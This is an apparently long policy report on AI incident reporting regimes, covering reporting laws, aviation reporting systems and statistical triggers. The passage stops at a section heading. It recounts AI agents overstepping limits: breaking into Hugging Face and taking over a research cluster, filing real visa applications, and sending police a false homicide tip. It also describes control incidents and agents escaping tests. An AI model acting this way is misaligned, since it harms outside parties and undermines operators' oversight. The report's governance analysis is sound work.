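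A run of successes is evidence of safety, but often weaker evidence than it seems. If a fault destroys one flight in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.96^24, or about 38 percent. Engineers could easily see such a record and conclude that a very dangerous fault was harmless.

Vaughan's evidence is a detailed history of one organisation, but experiments support part of the idea. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a clean success, although the decisions were the same and luck had prevented the near miss from becoming a failure. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that a near miss could instead make people more careful if the description emphasised how close the disaster had been.

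The term fits OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to continue a test after an alert, since the agents' behaviour had not yet harmed an outside company. It fits the Dutch case less well, because harm had already occurred. There, the court's approval gave officials a reason to regard the practice as normal, as safe flights had done at NASA.

Staff can also accept an extreme anomaly from the start, without any gradual drift. Hoffmann describes voice recognition software that a testing company used to detect cheating in English tests for British visas. The software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann attributes this to people's tendency to trust a machine's output and use it as their starting point.

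### Fatigue after false alarms

People may stop responding to warnings if too many prove false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of past warnings had been false alarms. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states, the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and the casualty data in the earlier study could not show why people were killed or injured. The effect is plausible but unsettled, and neither study concerned regulators.

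Ignoring unreliable warnings can be sensible, depending partly on how much it costs to check them. If 19 out of 20 complaints about a system are baseless and each costs €10,000 to investigate, finding a real fault costs €200,000 on average. That would be a small sum compared with the cost of a fault on the scale of Robodebt.

Neither benefits case is good evidence of this kind of fatigue, because the warnings were largely correct and officials had other reasons to reject them, including savings targets and fear of the cost of compensation.

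### Which AI incidents get a response

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports in the AIID. The database's editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. The tag was meant for official statements by whoever built or used the system, but only five of the 163 qualified. Most of the others described indirect comments by companies or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

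The study's percentages imply the following approximate rates.

| Who built and used the system | Incidents | With a tagged response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known organisation did both | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Neither party is known | 90 | 14 | 15% |
| All other incidents | 439 | 18 | 4% |

Incidents with no known culprit drew the most responses. About 80 percent of these incidents involved deepfakes, and Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because there was no one to hold responsible. Timing may also explain the pattern. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfake incidents were becoming common, so older incidents were less likely to be tagged.

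Richards and colleagues compared cases to find what substantive responses had in common, but they did not build a statistical model to predict them. Large technology companies did more when a regulator already had authority over the harm. They also seemed to do more for organisations than for ordinary users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened an official investigation within a month of a later incident that harmed an organisation. This is only weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of very different incidents.

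Harm caused by governments drew almost no response. The study found one, which covered two incidents of Detroit police using facial recognition. It came after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each. They used a language model to extract any response the article reported. The model found a response in 6,902 of the articles, and the researchers classified 6,893 of these.

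| Type of response | Share of classified entries, by database |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or legislators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

An entry could have several types of response. The table shows action of some kind often and denial rarely, but the researchers counted promises as well as completed actions and did not check whether either reduced harm. They also warn that silence or delay "rarely produces an article", so their figure for denial and avoidance is probably too low.

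The resulting distortion can be large. Suppose organisations act after 300 of 1,000 incidents and ignore the other 700. If journalists report 80 percent of the incidents that led to action but only 5 percent of those that were ignored, they will cover 240 of the first kind and 35 of the second. A reader would conclude that organisations act 87 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent. Robodebt's early victims would have been hard to find in such a record, because reporters have nothing new to write about when a government keeps sending letters.

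### How one case can crowd out another

A famous case can lead a regulator to neglect other cases if they all need the same staff. Suppose a regulator has ten investigators who each close four complaints a month, just enough to handle the 40 that arrive. A famous incident occupies six of them for three months. The other four fall behind by 24 complaints a month, leaving a backlog of 72. When the six return, the office can keep up with new complaints, but the backlog remains and every later complaint waits nearly two months longer. Two temporary investigators could clear the backlog in nine months.

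Legislatures have a similar limit, because a committee can hold only so many days of hearings and a government can pass only so many bills in a year. Ministers' attention is scarce too. From 2014 to 2018, the Dutch social affairs ministry worked on a new way of funding childcare while doing nothing for parents already in debt. The new system might have prevented future debts, but the ministry never introduced it.

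The best evidence of displacement comes from outside AI. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002 and found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympics or other big news. The Olympics don't affect how deadly a disaster is, so competition for news coverage is a convincing explanation.

For AI, the evidence of displacement is mostly indirect. The EU amendment that banned "nudification" apps also postponed other protections. This looks like displacement, but the Grok scandal cannot have originally caused the postponement, which was proposed before it. Brando Benifei's complaint about the AI Office's resources makes displacement plausible there, but it doesn't show that any particular case suffered.

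A famous incident can also draw attention to neglected ones, as the Hugging Face breach did when it prompted Anthropic to search its old records. But Anthropic was looking for similar incidents, so its search would not have uncovered a faulty benefits system. To test whether famous incidents take attention away from other harms, regulators could publish how long they take to deal with ordinary complaints. If waiting times rose after a famous incident while the number of new complaints stayed the same, the incident would be the likely cause.

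## What incident reporting rules catch and miss

A legal duty to report could reveal incidents that neither journalists nor victims make public. Several governments now impose this duty on the developers of the most advanced AI models. But the American states among them define a reportable incident so narrowly that none of the 2026 agent breaches clearly qualified, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

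### The rules as of December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
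| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the urgent cases |
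| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office |
| US guidance, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | A control incident or near miss | None in law, because the guidance is voluntary | Affected parties, federal agencies and the public |

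No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape from a test. Illinois has a law much like New York's, with the same deadline and starting date.

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident for frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Three involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially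 greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU's code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The public sees little of what companies report under these laws. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

### Control incidents and near misses

The American guidance defines a control incident by what the AI system did rather than by the harm that followed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI, including today's agents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or that weaken human oversight. The incident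 counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an agent follows malicious instructions that someone hid in a web page, the guidance does not treat this as a control incident, because an adversary directed the action.

A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident comes from an AI system. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But if an agent makes an unauthorised payment from its operator's account without breaking into anything, that is only a control incident. Password theft by a criminal who doesn't use AI is only a cybersecurity incident.

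A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The company narrowly avoided losing control, whether or not that loss would have hurt anyone. An agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage has therefore caused an incident under this guidance. The same event would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because an incident there requires actual harm.

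One incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 is a useful test of these definitions. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them.

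Nobody had told the model to use the live site, so the action was uninstructed. The task was limited to the practice copy, so the model also exceeded the task's limits. The only doubt is whether the action was significant. Twenty incomplete forms are trivial to an office that handles millions, but an agent that uses a real site instead of a simulation could do serious damage if the form ordered a payment or cancelled someone's medical treatment. So the episode is probably a control incident, and Hoefer thinks it looks like one.

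It is less clearly a cybersecurity incident. The model used a public form and didn't break into anything, but the standard US definition also includes violations of acceptable use policies, and the false applications may well have violated one. If a monitor had stopped the model after it found the live form but before it pressed "submit", the event would have been a near miss.

Catching the first application would have been useful mainly as a warning. If Anthropic had noticed it in May and changed the test, the other 19 might not have happened.

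### Four cases under the rules

The guidance came out after the first three of these events, so the last column applies it in retrospect.

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Not reportable, according to state officials | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the EU | Control incident |
| Visa applications | Not reportable | Very unlikely to be reportable | Probably a control incident |
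| False tip to Philadelphia police | Not reportable | Very unlikely to be reportable | Arguable |
| Signs of mental illness among ChatGPT users | Not reportable | Reportable only if the chatbot contributed to a death or serious harm | Outside its scope |

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The breach injured nobody. A high threshold spares a small state office from handling many minor reports, and it may suit an emergency service. But this one excluded the most informative AI failure of the year, so it is poorly suited to learning about failures.

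Fischer and Presta report that Europe's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the breach insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to disclose the breach. It caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, except arguably property damage. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI had also signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for a first report if a breach is serious enough to count. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff linked the intrusion to their own tests, so a first report would have been due by 25 July.

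The police tip is the hardest of the four to classify. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent Philadelphia police a message about seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases but "did not rule out form submissions". The model may therefore have stayed within its explicit limits, but the guidance also counts implicit limits, and hardly any operator would want its agent to lie to the police.

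Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police had not known about it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found it in their records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police still criticised Anthropic for taking so long.

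As with the Medicare breach, a 72-hour limit would have removed only part of the delay. The news would have come about a week earlier, but the 72 hours would not have begun until Anthropic noticed the incident, after roughly ten weeks. A company that rarely searches its records can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happens.

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the visa applications and the tip. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes them as having minimal real-world impact and being much less severe than the breaches the company had disclosed earlier. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It did not publicly name the organisations, partly at their request, but the State Department and the Philadelphia police then identified themselves.

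### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined more systematically which incidents such rules would miss. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on older rules in finance, public health and other fields, and arranged them as a flowchart. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the incident, whether similar incidents share a cause, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. In April 2026 they worked through ten incidents, asking what evidence was available at each point and how different facts would change the result.

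| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate, because governments need to coordinate | Cyber-espionage with Claude by a group linked to China; mass sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert, because others need the information | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
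| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting in Gaza; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage. Gomez and colleagues used the harder cases to identify four weaknesses in existing laws.

Most of the legal triggers require confirmed harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may see the theft but not the attack someone makes with the model a year later in another country. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to report a single case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak.

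Regulators also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, too low to escalate, although the total harm was far greater. EU rules already require banks to group computer failures with the same cause.

Some reporting thresholds are hard to apply. An engineer cannot easily tell from a log whether a model has infringed fundamental rights. California's threshold of 50 casualties is clear, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below it. However, that threshold applies to only one of the state's four triggers, and a single death can be enough for two of the others.

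Harms with no beginning or end are the hardest to fit into a report. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI would have to report this either continually or never, depending on whether the law treated it as an incident. Robodebt, Australia's unlawful debt scheme, was the same kind of harm.

These findings come from a careful reading of the rules and don't measure how many incidents the rules miss. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria and judged for themselves which results were right. Their criteria caught the deepfakes and the psychological harm partly because they allow similar cases to be grouped, which the laws generally do not. The scoring is also unclear. Both cases passed a test that required level 4 severity once the researchers considered each as a whole, but neither reached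 level 4 in any single category of harm, and the severity scale has no method for combining categories.

Excluding the school shooting was defensible under criteria based on whether AI caused the harm, because the chatbot allegedly offered a chance to detect the danger but did not create it. A regulator might still want to know how often companies fail to pass on such warnings.

The laws also leave out some developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law identifies risky models by the resources used to train them, but that an agent's autonomy, tools and setting also affect its risk. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot see what people do with their copies,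 so requiring it to report incidents it discovers would produce very few reports.

### Rules shaped by the last famous case

Officials often extend a reporting rule to cover whatever has just gone wrong. The EU did this with its Seveso rules on industrial accidents, named after the Italian town where a factory released dioxin in 1976. In 2000 cyanide spilled from a Romanian gold mine and a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede. In 2001 a store of ammonium nitrate blew up in Toulouse. The EU amended the rules in 2003 to cover more mining operations, more explosives and more ammonium nitrate. Each change was reasonable, but each followed a disaster that the existing rules had covered badly or not at all.

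The new American guidance is partly like this. It recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels and using computing infrastructure only once. Both measures would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to maintain their message board. But its definition of a control incident covers much more than incidents like the Hugging Face breach, including agents that move physical equipment without permission.

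The visa applications prompted the first action of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The break-ins at private companies had not led to such a demand, but this harmless episode involving the government's own website did. The demand may still have been worthwhile, since the break-ins were enough to justify it.

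The guidance that followed a week later grew out of earlier work. On 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, NIST, 2026). This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the October guidance the federal government's most detailed on cybersecurity in AI test environments, but companies remain free to ignore it.

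### Surges after publicity

Publicity can increase reports even when the danger has barely changed. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients in the tablets it sold in New Zealand. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, but it then received more than 1,400 over about 18 months, roughly 2,000 times the earlier rate. Tests showed that the tablets still contained the right amount of the active ingredient. Kate Faasse and colleagues later found that reports rose after television coverage, particularly reports of symptoms mentioned in the coverage. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but the change of ingredients is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

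Such surges do not follow every warning. In 2014 Keith Hoffman and colleagues examined reports on 100 drugs before and after US Food and Drug Administration safety alerts, and did the same for comparison dates without an alert. In the short term, reports rose after 21 of the alerts and 25 of the comparison dates. An official notice that few patients read may have much less effect on reporting than a frightening television story.

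Publicity is likely to affect AI incident reports too. The Hugging Face breach had already prompted Anthropic to review its old records, and a famous case can also make engineers more willing to report odd log entries. New York's count will start from zero in 2027 under a new law, so the first year's total cannot show whether incidents are becoming more common.

### Silence and defensive reporting

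A candid report sets out what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Suppose that honestly reporting an incident would lead to $5 million in legal costs for a company. If the company stays silent and someone finds out, it pays the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in New York. A company that cared only about money would report the incident if the chance of discovery were above 5/6, or 83 percent. If being caught would also lose the company $50 million in business, the threshold would fall to 5/56, or about 9 percent. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, lost far more than its fines after it failed to fully disclose an incident to regulators.

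But Cruise's victim and the emergency services knew what had happened. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had written to them, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without being caught. It reported the tip anyway, which suggests that money is not the only motive. American criminal law also poses a limited threat to companies, because the main computer crime statute requires intentional access, which is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. Tougher liability laws would give companies more reason to prevent incidents, but also more reason to hide them unless the laws protected honest reports.

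Danish aviation provides some evidence that fear keeps people from reporting incidents. In 2001 Denmark made aviation staff's reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year of the new system they filed more than 900. Many incidents had surely gone unreported before, but the law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection can't explain the whole increase.

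Fear can also lead companies to report too much. American banks risk heavy penalties if they miss a suspicious transaction but almost none if they report an innocent one. Together with other financial firms, they file more than four million reports a year. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that excessive penalties make such reports less informative, because investigators can no longer tell which ones the bank takes seriously. An AI lab could make its own reports less informative by reporting every blocked attempt to reach the internet as a near miss.

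## Reporting designs that resist distortion

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it had no system for telling other airlines. The crash led American aviation to set up a reporting system meant to overcome people's fear of speaking up.

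### Confidential reports in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it. Pilots might hesitate to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences, but NASA cannot punish them.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a form with an identity strip attached. NASA's analysts can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip and return it as proof that the pilot filed a report, keep no copy, and delete identifying details from the rest of the form. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it.

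The pilot also gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions. The violation must be inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days.

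These conditions partly answer the objection that confidentiality hides wrongdoing. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, and each recorded violation disqualifies a pilot from the waiver for five years. But a careless pilot whom nobody else catches could repeatedly file reports without the FAA ever knowing.

Denmark provides good evidence that confidentiality matters, because its aviation authority lost the power to keep reports confidential and later regained it. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the authority to disclose the contents of its reports. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. After a 2001 law restored confidentiality, reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75 percent, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory,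 Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The 2001 law also made reporting mandatory, which may explain some of the rise but not the earlier fall. Dekker and Laursen describe similar drops in other confidential systems when contributors risked being exposed in court proceedings.

Showing that the reports prevent accidents is much harder. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents this prevented. The number of reports doesn't help show it either. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* notes that reports in 2023 were 52 percent above their 2020 level, which NASA took as a good sign, but airlines also flew far more in 2023 than in the first year of the pandemic.

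Reports are more useful for showing where to look for problems. Danish officials learned from such reports that runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, were mainly a problem among leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout. They began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, perhaps because the campaign made pilots more likely to report them. They then fell to 9 by 2006.

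### An investigator that cannot punish

The NTSB investigates accidents, including Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the department's own rules might have contributed to an accident. Under the NTSB's regulations (NTSB, 2022), investigators can enter property and subpoena evidence, but they do not determine blame or liability. Companies involved in a crash can lend engineers to the investigation but cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and the NTSB alone decides the probable cause.

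This design counters the tendency to stop investigating once there is someone easy to blame. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined Uber's supervision and Arizona's oversight as well as the distracted operator's conduct.

The drawbacks are that NTSB investigations are slow and the agency can only recommend changes. The Tempe investigation took 20 months, and a regulator has to decide what to do before such an investigation ends. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, recipients carried out 82 percent of the 12,700 recommendations it has closed. If the roughly 2,800 that were still open are included, the share is about 67 percent. Tesla's recall to improve driver monitoring came more than six years after the NTSB recommended better monitoring.

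Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The table compares the two aviation systems on these dimensions.

| Dimension | ASRS | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and others report to NASA | Aircraft operators report to the NTSB |
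| Type of incident | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger developed | Mostly hazards and near misses | Accidents and some serious incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Open |
| What happens next | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Investigation and recommendations |

Neither system punishes anyone; that is the FAA's job. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to combine learning with accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim conclude that AI may need several reporting systems, each with one goal.

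### How health care copied the filing cabinets

Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that hospitals adopted incident reporting from aviation but largely left out the investigations. When a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, airlines quickly check every other aircraft of that type. Early advocates of patient safety hoped to imitate this response. According to Macrae, they instead reproduced something like British Airways' archive in 1989, when the airline had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of old investigations, most of them of only historic value.

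"We collect too much and do too little," Macrae writes of incident reporting. The reporting system of Britain's National Health Service contained 1.7 million incidents, about a fifth of them falls, and very little can be learned from one more report of an ordinary fall. Staff in many hospitals also report to their own managers, who may not pass on bad news.

Collecting reports is expensive too. A post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog estimates that staff time for reports costs one American hospital $1.6 million a year. Its national estimate is $2.4 billion for 30 million reports, or $80 each.

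In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from British primary care agreed that gathering more reports was not the answer, but argued for targeting particular problems or groups of staff. The two positions are compatible. A report is worth collecting if somebody learns something new from it and has time to act on it. A law that requires AI incident reports without paying for investigators would repeat the hospitals' mistake.

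### Exposure and missing reports

Exposure data keep people from mistaking growth in use for growth in danger. For AI agents, it might be suitable to report incidents per million tasks, with separate figures for each model version and setting. Regulators should choose the unit before they see the results, since adding ordinary transcripts to Anthropic's search cut its incident rate by a factor of about 3,000. Labs may consider their usage figures a commercial secret, but a regulator could collect them in confidence and publish only the rates.

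Overlapping sources can help estimate how many incidents go unreported, which exposure data do not reveal. Suppose an AI lab reports 60 incidents to a regulator and users report 40, with 24 incidents on both lists. The lab reported 24 of the users' 40, or 60 percent. If it reports the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60/0.6 = 100. However, striking incidents are likely to be on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

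Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that FAA systems recorded 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, recommends also combining several channels for AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. Each channel would catch some incidents that the others miss, but officials would need to match duplicates and use common definitions.

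### What AI labs should have to report

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The right-hand column considers what each might have changed.

| Recommendation | Possible effect on the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make labs report near misses | OpenAI might have had to report its agents' behaviour in June |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI could not argue that the rules apply only to released products |
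| Investigate serious cases independently | Investigators could have examined the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, which METR's inquiry did not cover |
| Make agents easier to trace | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents they were |
| Specify which data labs must keep | Investigators would not depend on what OpenAI chose to save |
| Test legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less reason to fear reporting the June alert |
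| Check that labs fix failures and share lessons | Anthropic might have found its own breaches, which began in April, sooner |

Experts disagree about the near-miss rule. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose limiting mandatory reporting at first to narrowly defined, severe events and making other reporting voluntary. They warn that vague requirements can overwhelm an agency with poor reports, and note that the US AI Safety Institute had only $10 million to spend in 2024. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, based on a meeting of 36 experts, also recommends voluntary channels for near misses.

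The argument for mandatory reporting is that a lab that reports a near miss mostly gets bad publicity, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake may avoid a suspension. A good compromise would be to require reports of a few kinds of near miss that software can detect, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, and leave the rest voluntary. Blocked attempts would not count, because including them would soon produce too many reports, the problem Macrae describes.

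IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting labs from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, but punishing them for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The protection should be at least as limited as what pilots get when they report incidents, because labs would have less reason to take care if one report could excuse months of recklessness.

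### Where AI differs from aviation

There are so few leading AI labs that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Anyone who read that "a lab's agents used a package service as a message board" would soon guess which lab. Protecting individual employees may therefore be more practical than protecting companies. A confidential channel run by an outside agency without power to punish would have given the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring another place to raise their concerns, though colleagues might still have guessed who they were.

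Having few labs also helps, because one lab can repair a model that millions of people use. But AI models change much faster than aircraft. A warning about an aircraft's wiring can stay useful for decades, while a lab may withdraw a model before an investigation into it ends. Investigators need the old version and its logs, so GovAI's rule on keeping data matters.

Even identifying the model can be difficult. A hospital's chatbot may use one company's model, another company's software and the hospital's own instructions. The Future Society reports that investigators often cannot tell which system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else people are using it. Contracts may also stop the companies from sharing data with one another.

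Anonymous users are even harder to reach. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake with downloaded software will not report it, and no company knows how many images people make with that software. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with Uber's fatal crash, after which regulators had an identifiable company to contact. Relying on victims, schools and websites to report deepfakes is more realistic than requiring developers to do so.

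### Deciding in advance when to act

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether an alert justified stopping a test, and they let the test continue. A trigger set in advance leaves less room for deciding on the spot. It can also restrain overreaction, because officials can point out that a widely reported event has not met the agreed threshold. But a lab can abandon a trigger that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitment to pause training.

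A control chart provides a trigger based on a rate. Factories have used such charts for about a century to distinguish ordinary variation from a machine that needs attention. If the normal rate is *r* incidents per million tasks and a company's agents complete *n* million tasks in a month, a simple upper limit is

*r* + 3√(*r*/*n*)

If incidents are independent, the square root is the standard deviation of the monthly rate. Suppose agents that handle customer refunds normally make two unauthorised payments per million tasks.

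| Month | Tasks | Incidents | Rate per million | Upper limit | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8 million | 18 | 2.25 | 3.5 | No |
| April | 18 million | 40 | 2.22 | 3.0 | No |
| May | 8 million | 30 | 3.75 | 3.5 | Yes |
| June | 2 million | 9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |

April has the most incidents only because the agents did more tasks that month, though a news story would probably have appeared then. May has fewer incidents but gives a genuine warning. June has the highest rate, but two million tasks are too few to rule out chance. With eight million tasks a month, chance alone would trigger a review only about once in 38 years. Crossing the limit should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic ban, because the chart does not show why the rate rose.

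Real incidents often cluster. If incidents were independent, the variance would equal the mean, but Abraham and colleagues found that it was 12 to 14 times the mean in their data, probably because several news reports can describe the same event. If the refund data varied that much, chance would trigger a review roughly one month in six. Raising March's limit to 7.2 would compensate for this, but then the rate could triple without triggering a review.

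Macrae makes a more basic objection, that report counts measure how willing people are to report, not how safe a system is. A television story that led more customers to complain could push the refund agents over the limit. Control charts therefore work best for incidents that software detects in the same way every month.

These charts also miss harm that is large but steady, because their baseline is the past rate. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake risk had stayed above its historical average for 43 months, yet no month crossed their limit of two standard deviations. The harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme could also have stayed within a chart's limits. A regulator can avoid this problem by setting the baseline at an acceptable rate instead of the usual one.

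Rates don't help with a first catastrophe either, because one disaster adds only one to the month's count, and a harm that has never happened has no normal rate to compare it with. Any system of triggers therefore needs some that respond to a single event, such as a death or an agent's escape from a test.

### Six phases, as in public health

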